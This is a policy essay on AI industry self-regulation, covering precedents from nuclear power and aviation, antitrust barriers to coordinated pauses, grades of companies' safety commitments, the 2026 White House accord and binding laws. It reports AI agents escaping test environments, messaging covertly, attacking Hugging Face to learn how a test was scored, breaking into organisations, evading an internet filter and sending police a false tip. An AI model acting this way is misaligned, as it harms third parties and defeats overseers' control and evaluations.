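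It is uncertain how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, was tightening its own rules in the same years. One of his cases suggests that INPO's peer pressure needed the NRC's power to close a plant behind it. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner had done little about it. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then took its complaints about the company's leadership to the board, and the two top executives soon left.

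Most nuclear utilities were also regional monopolies, an advantage that is relevant to proposals for an "INPO for AI." A utility in Pennsylvania lost no customers to one in Georgia when it shut down for repairs, and it could often recover the cost through regulated electricity prices. In the invented example, care cost the firm 2 because a rival might win the market, but for the utilities that cost was close to zero.

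Evidence from a much larger group of firms also supports the view that self-policing depends on the regulator. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations and report them. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that plants were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), they used data from 1993 to 2003 on plants subject to the Clean Air Act to study which ones kept a promise to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if they were under heavy surveillance or had made the promise without an explicit threat, and less likely if they had a poor record.

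Fear of punishment gets firms to join a voluntary scheme but does not make them sincere about complying. Regular inspection does more to make firms follow through than a threat when they sign, and voluntary schemes work worst for the firms that most need them. This makes King and Lenox's result less surprising, since Responsible Care had attracted some of the more polluting firms and then let them assess their own compliance.

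### When the inspectors work for the company

AI executives like the comparison with aviation, which has a strong regulator and extensive shared safety work. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, made it in September 2026 when he described safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone further in June. He wanted qualified third parties to test every frontier model and a government agency to have the power to block dangerous ones. The Decoder reports that he named the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his template.

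The FAA, however, relies on manufacturers for much of its checking. It lets them appoint employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to do everything itself. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The arrangement worked tolerably for years. Then two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had pushed the nose down.

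A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated and reported in September 2020 that Boeing had been under heavy pressure to catch up with a new Airbus model. It also reported that the regulator did not fully understand the software because Boeing had kept important details from it. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the certifying employees who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

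The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, yet it had not taken enough care, most likely because its managers misjudged the risk. The invented firm would take care if it had to bear a loss of 133, but only if it knew that care cut the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. If it believed the cut was 0.1 points, it would take care only if it had to bear 2,000, twice the loss to society as a whole. Frontier developers know far less about how their products fail than aircraft makers do. Letting them bear the consequences of their mistakes is fair, but it can't replace a check by somebody who doesn't share their optimism.

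### How frontier developers compare

The successful cases share five conditions: few firms, a reputation that all of them stand to lose, inspection, sanctions, and a regulator that will act if the industry doesn't.

| Condition | Chemical firms, 1990s | US nuclear utilities | Frontier developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No | Yes | Yes in the US; less so worldwide |
| Shared reputation | Partly | Strongly | Partly |
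| Inspection | Mostly self-reported | Regular, at every plant | Begun, on terms each company negotiates |
| Sanctions | Rare or none | Pressure from peers and insurer | Bad publicity |
| Regulator behind them | Yes, but not enforcing the code | Could close a plant | Has intervened, without published criteria |

Frontier developers meet the first condition best. A meeting of only three companies can be useful, and six signed the White House accord. But several Chinese developers are close behind, and an American agreement would not bind them.

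It is harder to judge whether AI companies share a reputation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents got out of their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Officials have treated the companies as a group at least once, much as nuclear operators are judged together. Fortune (2026) reports that officials restricted GPT-5.6 because they thought its capabilities resembled those behind the earlier shutdown of Anthropic's models. But unlike a utility's customers, an AI company's customers can leave a disgraced developer for a rival within a day, so one company's accident may also benefit its rivals.

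Inspection has advanced furthest at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He made the pledge without waiting for others to agree, and called on governments to require the same of every frontier company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

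Anthropic began to carry out the pledge in October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

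This access is substantial, and probably more than any outsider had before, but it took some negotiation. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the original pledge but argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it had not been fully carried out in practice, since evaluators were not getting everything that employees get.

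The more basic difficulty is that the company chooses its own inspector. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic says evaluators must be economically and operationally independent of the company, and that it compares the scheme with the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank doesn't select them or negotiate their terms, and can't dismiss them. METR has no such authority behind it, and if it found a serious breach, the most it could do is publish its findings. INPO's power also came from outside, as Peach Bottom showed, but INPO could appeal to the NRC.

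Bad publicity is therefore the main penalty for now. The White House can keep companies nervous, but it is a poor substitute for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it has no published criteria.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

Many employees of frontier AI developers seem to doubt that their companies can restrain themselves without outside help. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Within two days the number of signatories had passed 1,200. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government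 to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

The lab employees' reason amounts to a prisoner's dilemma. In their open letter, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

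In his September essay, Amodei turned the request into a plan. Embedded evaluators would come first, followed by common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. He had thought little of earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous models might behave. He now believed that even an extra year or two spent making models reliably follow human intentions could greatly reduce the danger. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. The embedded evaluators matter to the later steps because a company that slows down needs a way to know that its rivals have slowed down too.

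He also answers the race model with what he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is his own account, but OpenAI's quick promise to match the evaluator pledge fits it. In the invented example, a firm that attracts better engineers by taking care recovers part of the 2 it loses by doing so.

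The effect is likely to be strongest for practices that recruits can see and that cost little. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that the company is encouraging two races at once, and he doubts that the "top" is safe enough. Amodei does not claim that setting an example will be sufficient, and he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

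Self-interest could also explain all this. Established companies can gain from rules that newcomers can't afford, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his plan. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, called the plan the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. That suspicion is reasonable, especially about the executives, but it doesn't explain as well why more than a thousand employees signed a letter saying that their employers could not safely be left to set their own pace. Both explanations are reasons not to let the companies arrange matters among themselves.

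### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that wanted to slow down together might break the law by agreeing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh the harm such an agreement does to competition against its benefits. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever the justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is a classic example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and selling products.

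He tests the problem on the most detailed scheme available, from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Everyone investigates the danger, and work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

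The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides separately whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect anyone to stop. A formal contract to pause would be the most useful option but would carry the most legal risk. Felstead considers a middle course, in which each company signs separately with a common auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. That is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. His general point is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy INPO, because the notification, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold would also prove to a court that an agreement exists.

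Citing safety might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with the companies. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages if he is wrong.

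Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October the companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Lehane said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google.

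Lehane and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because the law treats safety talks and a joint slowdown differently. In 2014, the antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful guide for AI. That approach would cover a warning that a rival's model has a certain flaw, but it does not settle whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI, what capabilities to build or when to release them. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff has the same limit. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, it would protect the sharing of information on loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies. In September it was reportedly part of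 the annual defence bill.

So American developers can probably already work together to compare test methods, report flaws and write standards. They can't safely agree to measures that would lose them market share, where the temptation to cheat is greatest. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason to keep private agreements of that kind off limits, since a cartel could use the same arguments. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. A company that stopped would then be obeying the law and could not be accused of conspiring with its rivals. He thought such a statute unlikely in the near term. Five months later, Amodei listed principles he wanted Congress to write into law, including "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors.

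## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

Frontier developers have been making public safety promises since 2023, long enough to check whether they kept them. In July of that year, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, which the industry calls red-teaming, to share information about risks, to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems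 such as climate change. The promises were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

### Grading the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all 16 companies. The White House had never defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits which staff can access the weights. A company earned a point for each indicator it met, judging by documents it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole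 team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places. Five of the six signatories to the White House accord of September 2026 were among the graded companies. The sixth, xAI, made no commitment in 2023. The other five scored as follows.

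| Company | All 30 indicators | Red-teaming | Information sharing | Weight security | Outside reports of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The 16 companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir gets credit for its security practices. The average for outside reporting of flaws was 34%, although meeting that commitment takes little more than a reward scheme that covers AI systems. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk in the commitments, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

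Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Labelling of AI-generated content averaged 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which they would want to do anyway to sell them.

### What public documents can show

Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score zero. This probably explains much of the result on weights. If AI companies guard best against harm to themselves, as the members of Responsible Care did, weight security should be among their best areas. It seems more likely that they keep their security measures secret to avoid helping thieves than that they are careless with their most valuable property.

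The grading was lenient in other respects. Wang and colleagues gave points for steps that met a minimum standard, even when the company also did something that worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every indicator also counts equally, so a company can make up for having no insider-threat programme by funding AI education.

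The scores can't show whether the promises changed how companies behaved. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same credit as one that started because it had promised to. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the second group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The researchers also disagreed with some companies' claims to have kept their commitments. Meta, for example, counted its public releases as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

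They mainly criticize the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments define compliance precisely, fit each company's actual business, and let the public verify the results.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included several of the 2023 signatories, along with xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which went further than anything in the 2023 commitments.

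METR counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in 2025, including ten of the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Some signatories were slow to publish. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, promised a revised version within three months and took about six.

A promise of openness can also fail because people disagree about what a term means. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the early version experimental, so the dispute was partly about whether making an experimental version available to anyone counts as releasing it.

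Some states have since required companies by law to publish their frameworks, but each company still writes its own framework, chooses the thresholds and can revise both. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the Seoul text, a company is supposed to stop when the risk is too high, but OpenAI's clause makes that decision depend partly on what its competitors do.

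### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had made the firmest promise of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out safety levels modeled on those used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified the safeguards required for a dangerous capability. If a model reached that capability before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to hold back the release and, if necessary, pause training until they were.

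In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or similar weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections that its safety policy required. The protections were ready in time, so the company kept its promise without falling behind its competitors.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

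Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone might make nobody safer, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. This closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic also argued that the science of testing had not produced the clear thresholds the company had hoped for in 2023, and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

Critics replied that the exception applies in close races, which are the most dangerous kind and so the cases where the pledge mattered most. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that causes alarm. He was more positive about the new reports.

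Anthropic may well be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But if so, a voluntary promise cannot make a developer stop in a close race, and Anthropic's own argument supports binding rules. The company withdrew the pledge openly after 29 months and explained why, which is better than quietly breaking it. But anyone who had relied on the pledge, including legislators who thought it made a law less urgent, could no longer do so.

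### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies on whether their safety work is good enough, a harder test than the one Wang and colleagues set. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire they send to the companies. A panel of outside experts then gives school-style grades in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing.

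The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, received a D or slightly lower. Marks were lowest for "existential safety", which measures whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of systems more capable than people. No company scored above a D in that category.

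The institute is also a campaigning group that organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and it may have chosen areas in which the companies were bound to do badly. The panel's independence and the published evidence reduce that worry but do not remove it, because experts who accept such an invitation probably take the risks more seriously than most. Both exercises place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of the other companies, but they differ on how much that lead is worth, because a company can publish a document on nearly every topic and still have no convincing plan.

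### What the agents did in 2026

Both sets of grades rest largely on paperwork. In 2026, AI agents escaped from their developers' control several times, which tested the safeguards themselves.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. METR's investigation found that the agents, which OpenAI had believed were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

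On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. The July disclosure came soon after OpenAI's, which may have prompted Anthropic to review its past tests. If so, Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed a break-in for months.

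OpenAI disclosed in late September that its models had also made unexpected contact with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The company said the models saw only public information and compromised nothing, Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Further incidents involving Anthropic came to light in October. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the company's models had tried to get into websites at several levels of government, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

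By early August, Meta had also reported a testing incident. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, three of the accord's six signatories. Google is not among the three. It may have contained its agents better, looked less hard for incidents, or not disclosed what it found, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

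| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | What the company paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from the victim; OpenAI's part later in July | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned run until 28 August |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April | 30 July | Outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks, for several weeks |
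| OpenAI models contact US government sites | Summer | Late September | See the next row |
| OpenAI agent gets round an internet filter | 20 September | By 25 September | Most work on its most capable models that involves the use of tools |

### How much the pauses count for

The pauses are the best evidence for self-regulation, because they must have been expensive. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks in August. After the incident on 20 September, it halted training, testing and other use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. It said that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.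 Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns. No statute required these steps, and a simple model of companies racing each other would not have predicted them.

One of the pauses also followed from a safety framework. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" danger level. The company then stopped any internal work on Astra if that work did not meet stronger controls.

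The companies also deserve credit for their disclosures. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, publish independent accounts of the Hugging Face attack, and critics drew most of their material from the companies' own reports. But some states already require incident reports, so some disclosures may not have been voluntary.

However, the public waited more than three months to hear of Anthropic's earliest break-in. Worse, Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the information it needed, but nobody could make it act. An outside inspector with the power to stop a training run might have prevented the hacking.

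Most of the pauses also came after the damage was done, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Just over three weeks later, an agent in one of its training runs got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. Outsiders cannot tell whether a longer pause would have prevented that, because only OpenAI judged whether its controls were ready.

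OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best scorers in the 2025 study, disclosed the most serious incidents of 2026, which is awkward for anyone who relies on the grades. The two companies may just have had the most capable agents and looked hardest for problems. But a company can do well on red-teaming and information sharing and still fail to keep its own agents in a test environment.

### The White House accord

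The six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after this run of incidents. President Trump also signed it. The one-page text starts from the view that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. The companies commit to four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What the companies promised | What the text leaves open |
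|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to keep them from hacking "in unintended ways" | Which tests to run, which results are too dangerous, and what to do about them |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and to fix problems | Whether the team can stop a release |
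| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who counts as independent, how much access they get, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | To oversee the controls, receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | How quickly, and what happens if they don't |

The accord improves in some respects on the promises made in 2023. Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what "protecting children" would require, whereas an outsider could in principle check whether a company has an external auditor and a board committee. The accord's wording on hacking also covers the year's actual failures, in which agents entered systems they were never meant to enter.

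But the third layer is weaker than it sounds, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer running the power-network test sets the danger threshold so high that almost any model passes. Under the accord's wording, the controls would pass the audit as long as the developer ran the test as planned and applied its threshold correctly. A good auditor would object to the threshold, but the accord does not require auditors to examine it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common, government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

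The four layers also contain no equivalent of the Seoul promise. The companies have to fix problems, but they name no level of risk at which they would stop training a model or refuse to release it, and they don't promise to publish what the auditors find. Wang and colleagues' last recommendation, that the public should be able to verify compliance, has had little effect.

The companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, but the agreement itself set none. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even this could raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

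The accord contains no penalties. When asked about this, Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, and the companies say they will carry out the measures whether or not a law requires them. The people involved already disagree about what they achieved. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

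### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat some broken promises as deception, although the accord gives it no new powers. Its governing law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices. It has used this approach for years against companies that broke their privacy policies, which are also promises that companies write for themselves.

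The companies would first argue that they made these promises to the president, not to their customers. That argument is harder to make because the accord refers to building trust with "customers and the public" and the White House published it. A business that chose a developer's agent partly because of the promised audits would have a reasonable complaint if no audits took place.

A vague promise gives a company a better defence. If a company announced that it had hired an independent auditor but had not, it would have made a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have a fairly strong case. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the company could say that its controls were robust but that even good controls sometimes fail. The FTC would need evidence that the company knew its controls were inadequate, such as ignored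 internal warnings of the kind the New York Times described at OpenAI. The more precise promises that Wang and colleagues asked for would therefore be easier to enforce as well as to grade.

The FTC can also bring an unfairness claim, which does not depend on a promise. It has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Such a claim might suit a case in which an AI agent harmed people who had never read the developer's policies.

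Punishment can be slow even when the FTC has a good case. The commission can usually impose fines only after a company breaks a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2011 Facebook settled a complaint about broken privacy promises without a fine, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order. On that timetable, a frontier developer would release many more models before it paid a penalty.

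The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October the FTC sent both companies subpoenas. Engadget reports that it wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials. A lawyer would need these to compare what a company told its customers with what it did. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

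Ferguson, its chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm caused by their products. But he also helps lead the White House task force on AI, whose members are now working with the signatories to carry out the accord. A regulator who helps companies keep a promise may be reluctant to say they have broken it. State attorneys general have no such tie, and eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws.

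### Since the signing

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess AI risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, risks in biology, and how to keep models under control and companies accountable. It has 120 days, until February 2027, to do its work.

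On 3 December, members of the Trump AI task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That is fair, because the deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check.

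However, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably have to apply. The independent board committees are supposed to review compliance by 31 January, which is also the deadline for the standards, so a committee could meet on time before its company has any standards to comply with. The White House statement quoted by CNA says only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting, which is not quite a promise.

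## What do binding AI laws add, and where do they fall short?

A company that misses one of the White House accord's deadlines breaks no law, but a statute can bind a developer whether or not it agreed. xAI made no commitments to the Biden White House in 2023, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI models in 2025, but both must obey the EU's AI Act if they offer their models in Europe. A government can also demand documents a company would rather keep private, order it to withdraw a model, and fine it if it refuses.

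Legislators can claim a democratic mandate for this, because voters can remove them. Most Americans seem to want them to do more. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents to a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". But few voters can have a view on whether a company should report an accident within three days or fifteen, so the details depend on legislators and the people who lobby them.

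### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are. Developers based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. All developers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also give technical documentation to regulators and business customers.

The Act sets stricter duties for models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which it presumes carry "systemic risk". Their developers have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, as Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training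 or even after release, while they know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts.

A company can follow the code of practice as a recognised way to show that it complies with these duties. If it refuses, it has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, the developer in the power-network example would first propose its own threshold for how much hacking ability it could accept. It would then test the model, usually with outside evaluators, and send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk was acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that reasoning.

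Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, examine a model directly, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the power to fine had existed for only four months, too short a time to establish a record.

The Act reaches American companies because few of them want to give up European customers. Some of its effects should spread beyond Europe, since a company that tests a model for the AI Office doesn't need to test it again for users in Brazil. But a company can still keep a model out of the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with a new Llama model that could handle images, blaming unpredictable regulation. The Act also mostly applies once a model goes on the European market, while several of the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests inside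 American companies.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish a report with each new frontier model and protect employees who warn of serious dangers. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

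SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission would have to prove that a broken promise misled consumers, whereas California's attorney general need only show that the company departed from its framework. But a company can write its framework loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

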